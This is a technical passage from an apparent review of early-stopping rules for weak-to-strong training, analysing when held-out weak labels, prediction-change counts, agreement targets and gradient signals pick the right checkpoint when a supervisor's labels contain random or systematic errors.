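Benign overfitting also occurs in simpler models. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies linear classifiers in which the student exactly fits weak labels that are barely better than random guesses. As the number of weak labels grows, the student can go from guessing to near-perfect accuracy. It succeeds because its features emphasise the direction that separates the classes more strongly than the supervisor's features do. Each weak label gives a little evidence about that direction, and the errors largely cancel out over many labels.

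The student in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) has no such advantage. Supervisor and student are the same kind of linear regression model, both fit their data exactly, and neither stops early. The student still beats its supervisor if the number of weak labels is in an intermediate range. With too few labels, the student learns too little of the truth. With somewhat more, it can reproduce only part of the supervisor's function, and under the right conditions that part contains more truth than noise. With too many, it reproduces the noise as well. Limiting the number of labels therefore plays the same role as early stopping in Oliveira and Paquette's model.

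So extra labels can help a student in one linear model and hurt it in another, depending on whether the student's features favour the truth. When Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more random features than its supervisor, more labels helped if features were scarcer than labels, but too many labels removed the gain if labels were scarcer. In all of these cases, 100% accuracy on the weak labels is not enough to show that training went on too long.

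### When the student learns the errors first

Most evidence on the order of learning comes from experiments with randomly corrupted labels. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained several kinds of image network on such labels for up to 500 epochs. When some of the labels were still correct, test accuracy typically peaked early and then fell as the networks memorised the rest. Simple classifiers built from the networks' internal layers usually lost less accuracy after the peak. The networks had therefore kept information about the right answers that their outputs no longer reflected.

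Burns and colleagues found that students given randomly placed errors often kept improving to the end of training. This seems to conflict with the above, but their short training can explain the difference. Random errors have no pattern, so a network has to memorise each one separately. That usually takes many passes over the data, and their students made at most a few.

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) report the opposite order. They trained networks on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113) and replaced some of the training answers with random wrong ones. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong answers faster than the right ones. This happened with several optimisers and in both small and large networks.

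The explanation depends on every update using the whole training set. The examples with right answers and those with wrong answers each contribute their own direction to the update, which is the sum of the two. At the start of training, this combined update reduced the loss on both groups, and by more per example on the wrong answers because there were fewer of them. The effect was strongest when errors were rare.

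Liu and Lu found a similar order on MNIST with a three-layer network, but their numbers are weaker evidence than they look. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after one epoch. A network that gives the true digit 2.86% of the time gives one of the other nine digits 97.14% of the time. If these answers and the wrong labels are both spread evenly over the nine digits, about 10.8% of the wrong labels will match by accident. The network may therefore have memorised nothing and just been worse than chance at the true digits. After the second epoch, it matched more of the correct labels (46.29%) than of the wrong ones (6.47%).

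Small batches also weaken the effect. Liu and Lu point out that each batch then contains different wrong labels, so an update that helps the student fit one batch's wrong labels generally does not help it fit the next batch's. Burns and colleagues trained in small batches, so the effect probably matters little in their runs.

Modular addition poses another problem for early stopping. The networks quickly fitted their whole training set, but their accuracy on new sums improved substantially only much later, in runs of up to 200,000 epochs. A rule that stopped them early would have kept a student that had memorised answers but had not yet learned to add. In the terms of Oliveira and Paquette's model, the truth in this task is a slow component.

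Supervisor errors that are easy to learn are a bigger worry for weak-to-strong training. Suppose people tend to approve of longer answers whether or not they are correct. Length is about the easiest property for a student to detect, so the student may learn to prefer long answers well before it learns to judge difficult ones. In the two-component example, this corresponds to swapping the speeds, so that the error has a speed of 1 and the truth a speed of 0.05. The student's squared error is then 1.01 at t = 2 and 0.64 at t = 10, and it approaches the supervisor's 0.2525 only at the end of training. Stopping early at any point is therefore worse than training to the end.

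Neither Oliveira and Paquette nor Oh and colleagues allow for errors like this. Oliveira and Paquette assume that the supervisor fits the truth as well as its width allows, and when it is wide enough to learn the target, its errors are more intricate than the truth. In Oh and colleagues' task, the supervisor's wrong answers depend mostly on noise in the input, so the student can reproduce them only by memorising. A human supervisor's errors may not fit either description.

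Liu and Lu's closest evidence on patterned errors comes from a network that treats a + b and b + a as the same input. It could not fit random wrong answers that differed between the two orders. When Liu and Lu gave both orders the same wrong answer, a sufficiently wide network fitted all of them. So a student can learn errors that match its own structure even when it cannot learn unpatterned ones, but the experiment does not show that it learns them early.

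### Conditions that make an early peak likely

A researcher can check several relevant conditions without true labels for the student's task. The most obvious are that the student is much larger than its supervisor, that there are many weak labels, and that training makes only one or two passes over them. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, true accuracy fell early mainly when the models were far apart in size. With many labels, the student has more opportunity to learn what they have in common before it memorises individual ones. Making hundreds of passes over a small set of weak labels is closer to Oh and colleagues' run with 2,000 labels, in which longer training helped.

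One can also train several supervisors of the same kind, with different random starting points or different samples of the labelled data, and compare their answers. In Oliveira and Paquette's analysis, stopping avoids only the part of the error that varies from one supervisor to another. Frequent disagreement therefore suggests that stopping could help, if the student is slow to learn the varying part. Close agreement is harder to interpret, because the supervisors may all be right or all be making the same mistake.

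The supervisor's own training gives more evidence, because true labels are available at that stage. If the supervisor is much more accurate on its training examples than on new ones, it has probably overfitted, and Moniri and Hassani's results suggest that a more restrained student could improve on it. The researcher can also try to predict the supervisor's mistakes on the new examples from simple properties such as length, position or the presence of certain words. If a very small model can predict them, the student can probably learn them quickly, and an early peak becomes less likely. This check follows from the theory but has not been tested, and the supervisor may make different mistakes on harder problems than on those with known answers.

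The last condition is that the student can already do most of the task before it sees any weak labels. Testing it on easier problems of the same kind, with known answers, gives some indication of this. A student that solves them when prompted mainly needs to learn what task the labels are meant to teach, and it can often do that quickly. A student that fails on them may have to learn the rule itself during fine-tuning, as the networks did in modular addition, and its best checkpoint may come late or not at all.

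## Stopping on held-out weak labels

The simplest way to choose a stopping point without true labels is to have the weak supervisor label some extra inputs, keep them out of the student's training data, and pick the checkpoint that agrees most with those labels. This works well if the supervisor's mistakes are random. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the student can learn, agreement rises as the student learns them, so this method tends to pick a checkpoint that comes too late.

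### The procedure

1. Before training, set aside part of the weakly labelled data as a validation set. Neither the supervisor nor the student may train on these inputs, and related questions should again stay on the same side of the split.
2. Save checkpoints at regular intervals, with several in the first epoch if the student is much stronger than the supervisor.
3. Run every checkpoint on the validation inputs and score its answers against the weak labels.
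4. Keep the checkpoint with the best score, either after the full run or, to save computing time, when a patience setting halts it.

Researchers mostly use one of three scores: accuracy, cross-entropy loss or ROC AUC. Accuracy on the weak labels measures agreement, so the rule picks the checkpoint that agrees most with its supervisor. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the weak label, so a confident mismatch raises it far more than a hesitant one. ROC AUC, which EleutherAI also used for PGR, is computed here with weak labels in place of true ones. It depends only on how the student ranks the inputs, so it does not change if the student becomes more inclined to answer "yes" to everything.

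EleutherAI decided when to stop training its Llama 3 student by measuring the student's ROC AUC against a Qwen supervisor's labels on held-out examples. The same supervisor had labelled the training data. EleutherAI trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small number of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. Most runs also used the confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own answers. Because that loss already discourages the student from imitating the supervisor, the stopping rule probably had less effect than it would in ordinary fine-tuning.

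EleutherAI's explanation of weak-to-strong training gives a reason to doubt that stopping on held-out weak labels ends training at the right time. According to this explanation, weak labels are better evidence of the supervisor's habits than of the truth, and the student does well because pre-training has inclined it towards the truth. Held-out weak labels are also better evidence of the supervisor's habits than of the truth, which fits EleutherAI's call for a more reliable signal.

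### When the supervisor's mistakes are random

Take a yes-or-no task in which the supervisor knows every answer but flips each label at random with probability ρ. Let A be the student's true accuracy. The student matches a weak label in two cases: it is right and the label is intact, which happens with probability A(1 − ρ), or it is wrong and the label is flipped, which happens with probability (1 − A)ρ. Adding the two gives

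measured accuracy = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × A

As long as ρ is below one half, measured accuracy rises and falls with true accuracy, so both peak at the same checkpoint. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing ρ.

Stopping on held-out weak labels works only if the student has not trained on those labels, because it can memorise the flipped labels in its training set but cannot predict which validation labels are flipped.

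Random flips make the peak harder to see. At a flip rate of ρ = 0.2, a fall in true accuracy from 0.81 to 0.78 appears as a fall from 0.686 to 0.668, or 1.8 points instead of 3. At ρ = 0.4, it would be only 0.6 points. Distinguishing two checkpoints as reliably as with true labels takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many validation examples, or about 2.8 times as many at ρ = 0.2 and 25 times at ρ = 0.4. This is practical if the supervisor is a model and unlabelled inputs are plentiful, but much less so if the supervisors are people.

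The formula also requires the supervisor's error rate to be the same for both answers. Suppose half of the questions have the answer "yes", and the supervisor mislabels a random 40% of those but labels all the others correctly. Between two checkpoints, the student loses 5 points of accuracy on the "yes" questions and gains 3 on the "no" questions, so its true accuracy falls by 1 point. Measured against the weak labels, the loss is only a fifth as large, because 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, but the gain is unchanged. Measured accuracy therefore rises by 1 point, and the rule selects the worse checkpoint.

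ROC AUC does not have this weakness. If α is the share of positive weak labels that are wrong and β the share of negative ones that are wrong, and the mistakes are random within each true class, then

measured AUC = (α + β)/2 + (1 − α − β) × true AUC

AUC on the weak labels and AUC on the true labels peak at the same checkpoint whenever α + β is less than 1, even if the supervisor errs far more often in one direction. AUC is therefore a sensible choice when the supervisor favours one answer. The checkpoint with the best true AUC may still not have the best true accuracy, since accuracy also depends on the student's threshold for answering "yes" rather than "no".

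### Noisy Early Stopping

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, studied this rule in detail for networks that classify images. The basic argument is older, and they credit Manwani and Sastry and also Ghosh and colleagues with earlier versions of it for two classes. With c classes, and a noise rate η spread evenly over the wrong ones, the relation becomes

measured error = η + (1 − cη/(c − 1)) × true error

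Measured and true error then rise and fall together as long as the noise rate η is below (c − 1)/c, where c is the number of classes. For ten classes, that limit is 90%. Toner and Storkey trained a network on MNIST with 36% label noise and, after each epoch, plotted its accuracy on noisy labels against its accuracy on true labels. The points lay almost exactly on the predicted line.

Toner and Storkey also proved that no other kind of label noise has this guarantee. For any other kind, there is some dataset and some set of models for which the lowest measured error does not identify the best model. In a test with decision trees, they gave 42% of the examples in each class the label of one particular other class, then used the noisy validation labels to choose the tree's depth. The chosen depth had a true accuracy 18% below the best available. When they trained a neural network on the same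 data, however, noisy and true accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch, and their theory did not explain why.

The main experiments covered ten noisy image datasets and six loss functions, with three runs of each combination. Training ran for at most 100 to 150 epochs and stopped early after 10 epochs without improvement. Stopping on noisy labels matched or beat stopping on true labels in 93% of the combinations, and it beat training to the end in 75%.

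The 93% is lenient because it counts every case where the two rules' uncertainty ranges overlap. In one such case, the noisy rule averaged 53.9% and the clean rule 75.1%, but the ranges overlapped because the noisy rule's results varied so much between runs. The average accuracies are better evidence, and they also support using the noisy rule. In 49 of the 60 combinations, it was either ahead of the clean rule or less than one point behind, and the median shortfall was below 0.1 points.

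These figures compare two versions of the same stopping rule, so they do not measure stopping regret. On CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs) with uneven label noise, both versions did worse than training to the end for each of the six loss functions. With one loss function, accuracy was 84.6% under the noisy rule, 85.4% under the clean rule and 89.6% after the full run. Using noisy labels instead of true ones lowered accuracy by less than a point, while stopping early lowered it by at least four. One possible cause, which Toner and Storkey mention, is that when only about 5% of the labels are wrong, true accuracy can fall after its first peak and then rise to a higher one. A run with a short patience stops before reaching the higher peak. Completing the run and choosing a checkpoint afterwards avoids this problem.

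The most important limit for weak-to-strong training is that the label noise must be what Toner and Storkey call class-preserving, meaning that the most likely noisy label for every input is the class most likely to be correct. The condition fails if, for example, more wolves are labelled as dogs than as wolves. On two of the datasets, they raised the noise rate until the condition failed, at 33% on one and 90% on the other. Stopping on noisy labels gave the same accuracy as stopping on clean labels until the noise passed that rate, and the accuracies diverged as soon as it did.

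A trained supervisor breaks this condition on every question it gets wrong. It gives the same answer each time it sees a question, so the most likely label for each of those questions is wrong. Even a supervisor that is right 95% of the time breaks the condition on the other 5% of questions.

Human labellers may come closer to meeting this condition. Toner and Storkey imagine a group of labellers, from novices to experts, who divide the examples among themselves. Each label then depends partly on who happens to see the example, and the condition holds if most of the group would label that example correctly. It fails on questions where most people make the same mistake, which are also the questions where a student more capable than its human supervisors would have the most to add.

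### Why systematic mistakes mislead the rule

Let p be the supervisor's accuracy on a yes-or-no task. Let a be the student's accuracy on the questions that the supervisor gets right, and b its accuracy on those that the supervisor gets wrong. The earlier formulas for accuracy and agreement then become

true accuracy = pa + (1 − p)b

agreement = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

When a student corrects one of the supervisor's mistakes, its accuracy rises but its agreement with the supervisor's labels falls. The table shows two checkpoints from an invented run in which the supervisor's accuracy is 0.8.

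| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the supervisor is right (a) | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy where the supervisor is wrong (b) | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| True accuracy | 0.846 | 0.828 |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 0.826 | 0.908 |

Out of every hundred questions, the later checkpoint gets 3.2 more right among those the supervisor labels correctly and 5 fewer right among those it labels incorrectly. Its true accuracy is therefore 1.8 points lower, but its score on the weak labels is 8.2 points higher. The stopping rule selects this checkpoint, and no reasonable patience setting would have stopped training before it.

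The formulas also show exactly when the rule can be trusted. Write Δa and Δb for the changes in a and b between two checkpoints. True accuracy and agreement move in the same direction only if

p × |Δa| > (1 − p) × |Δb|

In words, the student's net change must be larger on the questions the supervisor gets right than on the ones the supervisor gets wrong. Random flips always meet this condition when fewer than half the labels are wrong, which makes p larger than 1 − p. The student cannot predict which labels are flipped, so a and b stay equal.

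When the supervisor's mistakes are systematic, the condition is more likely to hold early in training than late. At first the student is still learning the task, and a rises quickly. The supervisor gets most questions right, so those questions have a large effect on agreement, and the rule correctly selects later checkpoints over earlier ones. By the time true accuracy peaks, a may be close to its limit while b starts to fall. In that case, agreement keeps rising after the peak.

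The rule can still detect ordinary memorising, which tends to lower a. This may be why stopping on weak labels helped somewhat on the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, where students saw every example twice. The checkpoints it chose still fell about 10 points of PGR short of the best checkpoint. The comparison did not separate memorising from imitation, so this explanation is only plausible.

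In the two-component example from the previous section, the best stopping point is near t = 3.7, but the student's squared error against the weak labels falls from 0.348 at t = 1 to 0.173 at t = 3.7 and 0.092 at t = 10. This error never rises, so the rule would never stop the run.

A larger validation set does not solve the problem, because it only measures agreement with the weak labels more precisely, and agreement is the wrong quantity to maximise. Toner and Storkey make the same point with an example from regression. If someone adds a small positive amount to the labels in both the training and the validation data, a model can learn to guess too high, and checking it on the validation data will not expose the error.

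### Accuracy or loss as the score

The guarantee for random flips applies to accuracy and does not carry over to cross-entropy loss. Suppose the supervisor flips 20% of the labels at random, and compare three students:

| Probability given to the chosen answer | True accuracy | Loss on weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 95% | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 100% | 0.93 |

The confident student is always right but has by far the highest loss, because its loss on each flipped label is 4.6, compared with 1.6 for a student that gives its answer a probability of 0.80. Its overall loss is higher even than that of a student that gets one question in twenty wrong. Students usually become more confident as they train, so weak-label loss can start to rise while true accuracy is still improving, and stopping at that point may be too early. If the supervisor's mistakes are easy to learn, the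 loss can instead keep falling, as in the two-component example, and training then stops too late.

Loss is an unreliable guide to accuracy even when the validation labels are true. A few examples with very large losses can raise the average while the number of correct answers stays the same or grows. Apicella and colleagues measured how much this matters, and also tried C-Loss, a score that limits how much any single example can contribute. The table shows the 95th percentile of their relative gap in accuracy for networks trained with cross-entropy, so only 5% of runs had a larger gap.

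| Data and procedure | Chosen by cross-entropy | Chosen by C-Loss | Chosen by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, choosing after the full run | 12.5% | 19.3% | 10.4% |
| Tabular, halting with a patience of 20 | 17.1% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| Images, choosing after the full run | 18.3% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Images, halting with a patience of 20 | 18.3% | 1.6% | 3.0% |

On images, accuracy left a far smaller gap than cross-entropy, even when it was also used to decide when to halt the run. C-Loss did well on images under both procedures, and its cap would also limit the penalty when the strong model confidently contradicts a wrong weak label. But it had the largest gap of the three in one of the tabular comparisons, so it isn't a safe default either.

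Apicella and colleagues used true validation labels and tested no language models, so their results can't tell us how far a checkpoint chosen with weak labels would be from the best one. The results do suggest that choosing by loss adds a second source of error to the error in the labels. For someone who has only weak labels and can complete the full training run, accuracy or AUC on a large validation set is a more defensible criterion than loss.

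### Soft and hard weak labels

Accuracy and AUC both need hard labels, so a researcher with soft ones has to convert them, usually by treating any probability above 0.5 as "yes". This discards the supervisor's confidence, since labels of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes".

Giving the student partial credit keeps the information in the soft labels. If the soft label is 0.8 for "yes", the student scores 0.8 for answering "yes" and 0.2 for answering "no". When the soft label is close to 0.5, the student scores about the same for either answer, so these questions no longer add much noise to the comparison between checkpoints.

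Partial credit reduces the reward for imitation but does not remove it. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 on each of 100 questions and its probabilities are accurate, so the correct answer is "yes" for 80 of them and "no" for 20.

| | True score | Score on hard weak labels | Score on soft weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student that answers every question correctly | 100 | 80 | 68 |
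| Student that copies the supervisor | 80 | 100 | 80 |

The copying student scores 20 points higher than the correct student on hard labels and 12 points higher on soft ones. Even a perfectly calibrated supervisor's labels don't show which 20 of its answers are wrong, so the correct student loses credit on each of those questions. Cross-entropy on soft labels has the same bias, since it is lowest for a student that reports 0.8 on every question.

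Labels that the supervisor gives with high confidence are more often right, but validating only on them would leave mostly easy questions, on which the later checkpoints may all score about the same. The remaining label errors would be the supervisor's confident mistakes, which are likely to be systematic.

### Evidence from text classification

Research on text classification has studied the same problem under the name weak supervision. The labels come from simple hand-written rules, each of which either labels a text or abstains. For example, a rule might mark a review as positive if it contains the word "excellent". It will mislabel every review that says the food was far from excellent. Such mistakes are systematic, which makes them easy for a language model to learn.

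Researchers in this field usually assume they have a small validation set with true labels. *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision* (2022) explains that weak labels of unknown quality can differ from the true ones to any extent, so there is no limit to the error of a model that learns from them alone. With true labels, researchers can stop training before the model fully fits the mistakes in the weak labels.

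*Weaker Than You Think* (2023) found that the published methods depended heavily on the few true labels used to choose the model. When weak labels were used instead, the trained models usually did little or no better than the weak labels. Accuracy measured during training suggested that this happened because, without early stopping, the models' predictions moved closer to the weak labels as training continued.

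This is probably the closest evidence on how the stopping rule performs when mistakes are systematic. Like a strong student, the models were pretrained and encoded more about language than the source of their labels. But the rule-based labels are cruder than a small language model's, and their mistakes may be easier to copy, so the stopping rule may fail less completely in weak-to-strong training. Consistent with that, Burns and colleagues found a smaller but real gain on their language tasks.

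The true labels were also more useful for training than for validation. In *Weaker Than You Think*, a model trained on them generally did as well as more elaborate methods that used them only to choose a checkpoint, even with as few as five examples per class. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) made this comparison a standard test, in which weak supervision counts as useful only if it beats a model trained on the validation labels alone. A weak-to-strong result that relies on a small true-labelled validation set needs the same comparison, and it provides little evidence about what would happen without that set.

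### Validating with a second supervisor

The failure comes from using the same supervisor for training and validation. A result from Toner and Storkey suggests a partial remedy. They proved that the noisy rule still finds the best model when the noise varies between inputs, provided that it is spread evenly over the wrong classes and the models' answers are uncorrelated with it. They doubted that models trained on data with the same noise would meet the second condition. That condition is more plausible if the validation labels come from a different supervisor, whose mistakes the student has never seen.

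Suppose the second supervisor is also right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first supervisor and the student. When the student is scored on the second supervisor's labels, those mistakes then act as random flips with ρ = 0.2. In the invented run above, the student's true accuracy fell from 0.846 to 0.828. Its score on the second supervisor's labels would fall from 0.708 to 0.697, so the rule would correctly choose the earlier checkpoint.

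Two supervisors that find the same questions difficult will not be independent in this way. Suppose the second supervisor is right on 85% of the questions that the first gets right. For the score to fall in this example, the second supervisor must be right on more than about 72% of the questions that the first gets wrong, assuming that the two models' remaining mistakes are unrelated. If it is right on only half of them, copying the first supervisor's mistakes does not lower the student's score, and the score rises because the student is still improving on other questions.

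This requirement is hard to meet, because two small models from the same family, or two people with the same training, may well share more than half their mistakes. A supervisor with different expertise or different pre-training data would be a better choice, even if somewhat less accurate overall. The researcher can estimate the overlap on easier problems with known answers, but it may be larger on harder ones.

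## Stopping on signals from the training set

Held-out weak labels measure how well the student predicts its supervisor, so they are a poor guide to when it begins copying the supervisor's systematic mistakes. Other stopping rules that need no true labels use signals from the training run: how often the student changes its answers on the training examples, how many weak labels it has fitted, and how much the updates from different batches conflict. These rules are meant to stop training when the student has learned most of the correct labels and is about to start learning the wrong ones. They work well on noisy image data, but there may be no such point when the supervisor's mistakes are systematic.

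### Label Wave

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) proposed a rule called Label Wave, which counts how often the student's predictions change and does not use the labels.

1. After each epoch, run the student on the training inputs and record the class it predicts for each one.
2. Count the inputs whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.
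3. Average the last few counts to smooth out chance fluctuations.
4. Save the student whenever this average reaches a new low. Halt when the patience runs out, and keep the last saved copy.

The rule is meant to find the first minimum, which may not be the lowest. Suppose the smoothed counts are 9,000, 6,000, 4,500, 3,800, 4,400, 5,200, 5,000, 3,000 and 1,500. With a patience of two or three epochs, the rule returns the fourth checkpoint. With a patience of four, training reaches a new low of 3,000 and continues to the end. A long patience is therefore risky here, and someone choosing among saved checkpoints after the full run should also take the first clear minimum.

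Yuan and colleagues explain this pattern by dividing training into three stages. First, the student learns patterns that many examples share, so its answers settle and its test error falls. Next, it starts to fit the wrong labels, which also disturbs its answers on other examples, so both the count and the test error rise. Finally, it memorises the labels one by one, and its answers settle again, but its test accuracy doesn't recover.

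They observed these stages in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels replaced at random. After test accuracy peaked, the network no longer gave the right answer for eight epochs in a row on more than half of the correctly labelled training images. So the wrong labels also disrupted its predictions on many correctly labelled images. The evidence is empirical, and Yuan and colleagues do not prove that the first minimum has to come at the right time.

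Smoothing helps up to a point. The correlation between the count and test accuracy was −0.86 without smoothing, −0.96 with an average over three epochs and −0.94 with an average over ten.

### How close Label Wave comes to the best checkpoint

Yuan and colleagues measured stopping regret directly by comparing the checkpoint that Label Wave chose with the most accurate one in the run. The table shows some of their results, averaged over five runs.

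| Data | Source of the wrong labels | Best checkpoint (%) | Label Wave (%) | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial, 40%, depending on the image | 77.69 | 76.81 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10N | Human labellers, about 40% | 76.23 | 75.98 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100N | Human labellers, about 40% | 47.48 | 47.04 | 0.44 |
| Clothing1M | Real-world errors | 70.56 | 70.12 | 0.44 |
| Food101 | Real-world errors | 80.73 | 80.12 | 0.61 |
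| NEWS (news articles) | Artificial | 42.58 | 42.06 | 0.52 |

The regret was between 0.15 and 0.93 points in nearly all the settings tested, which included error rates from 10% to 80% and several network designs, learning rates and optimisers. In two settings, however, Label Wave's average was about 0.3 points above the best checkpoint's. That is impossible if both averages come from the same runs and test images, so differences of a few tenths of a point in these results mean little.

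Label Wave also did better than stopping on held-out noisy labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors, it reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 80.3% when Yuan and colleagues held out 5% of the data and 77.4% when they held out 30%. The best checkpoint reached 81.8%. Much of this advantage probably comes from training on all the data, which would matter less in weak-to-strong training because the supervisor model can easily label more inputs. But when Yuan and colleagues gave both rules the same subsets of 250 to 16,000 examples, Label Wave still ranked the checkpoints more accurately. Toner and Storkey found that held-out noisy labels were nearly as good as true ones for stopping, so either signal is usable for errors of this kind.

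Label Wave has more trouble with a supervisor's systematic mistakes than with random ones. Random wrong labels make the student's predictions unstable because they contradict the labels of similar examples. But if the supervisor always approves long answers, many examples support the same mistake, and the student can learn it gradually without its other predictions becoming unstable.

The count also doesn't distinguish between a corrected answer and a new mistake. In a hypothetical run on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the student corrects fewer of its supervisor's mistakes over time and copies more of them.

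| Interval between checkpoints | Answers corrected | New mistakes | Changes counted | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5 | 45 | +35 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 28 | +12 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 15 | −5 |

Accuracy starts to fall in the fourth interval, but the count has been falling throughout, so Label Wave would let training continue.

Yuan and colleagues warn that Label Wave does not apply when few or no labels are wrong, or when other measures already keep the student from fitting wrong labels. There may then be no unstable stage and no minimum in the count. They add that early stopping may be unnecessary in such cases, since test error often keeps falling. This reasoning fails when the mistakes are systematic, because the count can lack a minimum even though accuracy has peaked.

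### Stopping at the supervisor's accuracy

If the supervisor is right on 80% of the training examples, a student that has learned all the correct labels and none of the wrong ones will agree with 80% of the labels. This suggests stopping when the student's agreement with the training labels reaches the supervisor's accuracy.

Song, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?*, used a rule of this kind in a method called Prestopping. They stopped training when the network's error on the given labels fell to the known share of wrong labels. The rule assumes that the network fits every correct label before any wrong one, so that at this point it has fitted all the correct labels and none of the wrong ones.

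In practice the two phases overlap. The rule did worse than stopping based on a small validation set with true labels, and Song and colleagues suggested stopping slightly earlier than it indicates. They did not measure the rule's stopping regret, because they measured test error only after Prestopping had continued training the network on the examples it had fitted so far.

The overlap depends on the kind of mistake. With 40% of the labels wrong on CIFAR-100, the network started memorising wrong labels sooner when all the mislabelled images in a class had the same wrong label than when the mistakes were spread evenly across classes. A weak supervisor's mistakes are probably closer to the first kind, so its student may have fitted many wrong labels by the time its agreement with the supervisor's labels reaches the supervisor's accuracy.

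The best theoretical support for the rule comes from Oh and colleagues, who proved that, with abundant data, the student at one point fits every correct training label and no wrong one. But a student can reach the same agreement while fitting some wrong labels and missing some correct ones. In their run with 2,000 labels, where accuracy rose sooner on the training labels than on new inputs, agreement probably passed the supervisor's accuracy of 0.851 while the student was still less accurate than its supervisor. In that case, the rule would have stopped training too early, since the student later did better.

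Suppose a supervisor is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no training questions, and the student agrees with the supervisor on 80 of the 100. The student's accuracy then depends on how many of the 20 disagreements are on questions the supervisor got wrong.

| Disagreements where the supervisor is right | Disagreements where the supervisor is wrong | Student's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.00 |
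| 8 | 12 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.76 |

If e is the share of all questions on which the student rejects a correct label, then at this level of agreement

true accuracy = 1 − 2e

Agreement is the same whichever labels the student disagrees with, but the student beats its supervisor only if more than half of the disagreements fall on wrong labels. In the worst case, all 20 fall on correct labels and the student's accuracy is 0.60.

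The supervisor's accuracy is also the right target only for a student that can answer every training question correctly. Suppose the supervisor gets 80 of 100 questions right and the student's best checkpoint gets 90. If the checkpoint's mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor's, the two agree on about 74 questions, so the rule keeps training past that checkpoint. If 8 of its 10 mistakes are on questions that the supervisor also gets wrong, they agree on 86, so the rule stops before reaching it. The rule can therefore stop too late or too early even when the researcher knows the supervisor's accuracy exactly.

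### Estimating the supervisor's accuracy

Song and colleagues assumed that the share of wrong labels was known. In weak-to-strong training, a researcher has to estimate it, and can do so in at least three ways without true labels for the student's task.

The supervisor's accuracy on easier problems with known answers gives a first estimate of its accuracy on the training set, but this is probably too high because supervisors make more mistakes on harder problems. Another estimate is the average probability the supervisor gives its own answers, which is also too high if the supervisor is overconfident.

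The third way is to compare two supervisors. If both have accuracy p on yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, the share of questions on which they agree is

q = p² + (1 − p)²

For supervisors that do better than chance, this gives

p = (1 + √(2q − 1)) / 2

If two supervisors agree on 68% of questions, the formula estimates their accuracy at 80%. But supervisors with similar training tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the estimate too high. Two supervisors that are each 80% accurate and make independent mistakes are both wrong on 4 questions in every 100. If their mistakes overlap more, so that both are wrong on 7, they agree on 74% and the formula gives about 85%.

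An error in the estimate limits how accurate the student can be when the rule halts training. On yes-or-no training questions,

true accuracy ≤ 1 − |agreement − p|

If p is 0.80 and the estimate is 0.85, a student whose agreement has reached the estimate agrees with at least 5 wrong labels in every 100. If the estimate is 0.75, it disagrees with at least 5 correct labels in every 100. In both cases, its accuracy on the training questions is at most 95%.

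An estimate that is too high usually shifts the stopping time more than one that is too low by the same amount, because agreement tends to rise more slowly later in training. Suppose agreement gains a point every 10 updates until it reaches 0.80, the correct stopping point, and a point every 50 updates after that. An estimate 4 points too low stops training 40 updates early, while one 4 points too high stops it 200 updates late. If agreement never reaches the estimate, training runs to the end. Since all three methods are likely to give estimates that are too high, it makes sense to stop at a level of agreement a little below the estimate, which fits Song and colleagues' advice to stop slightly early.

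A flat stretch in the agreement curve would be better evidence than the curve's level. If the student learns the correct labels first and the wrong ones later, agreement should level off between the two phases. Few answers should change during this stretch, so Label Wave, which doesn't need an estimate of the supervisor's accuracy, would reach its first minimum at about the same time. If agreement rises steadily past the estimate, the student has probably been learning correct and wrong labels together, and the rule's main assumption fails. This comparison follows from the reasoning behind the two rules but is untested.

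### Gradients and deliberately random labels

A gradient describes how a small change in each of the student's parameters would affect its loss. Each batch of training examples produces a gradient, which the optimiser uses to update the student. Two stopping rules compare these gradients with each other or with the noise in them.

Forouzesh and Thiran (2021), in *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, measured the distance between the gradients of different batches:

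gradient disparity = ‖g₁ − g₂‖

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of two batches. If the batches teach the student the same pattern, their gradients should be similar. If the student is memorising details that occur in only one batch, an update on that batch may make it worse on the other, and the distance grows. Forouzesh and Thiran averaged the distance over all pairs among five batches, after rescaling the losses so that values from early and late in training were comparable. They halted training once the average had risen in five epochs, whether or not those epochs were consecutive.

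The measure comes from a bound on how much worse the student does on one batch after training on another. The bound reduces to this distance if random variation in the parameters is normally distributed with constant variance. The evidence for the stopping rule itself comes from experiments.

With half of the MNIST labels randomised, the rule reached 97.32% test accuracy and ten-fold cross-validation reached 97.28%. Ten-fold cross-validation trains ten times, each time holding out a different tenth of the data for validation. On a small subset of CIFAR-100, the rule reached 3.68% and cross-validation reached 1.59%. Random guessing among 100 classes would get 1%, so neither model was useful.

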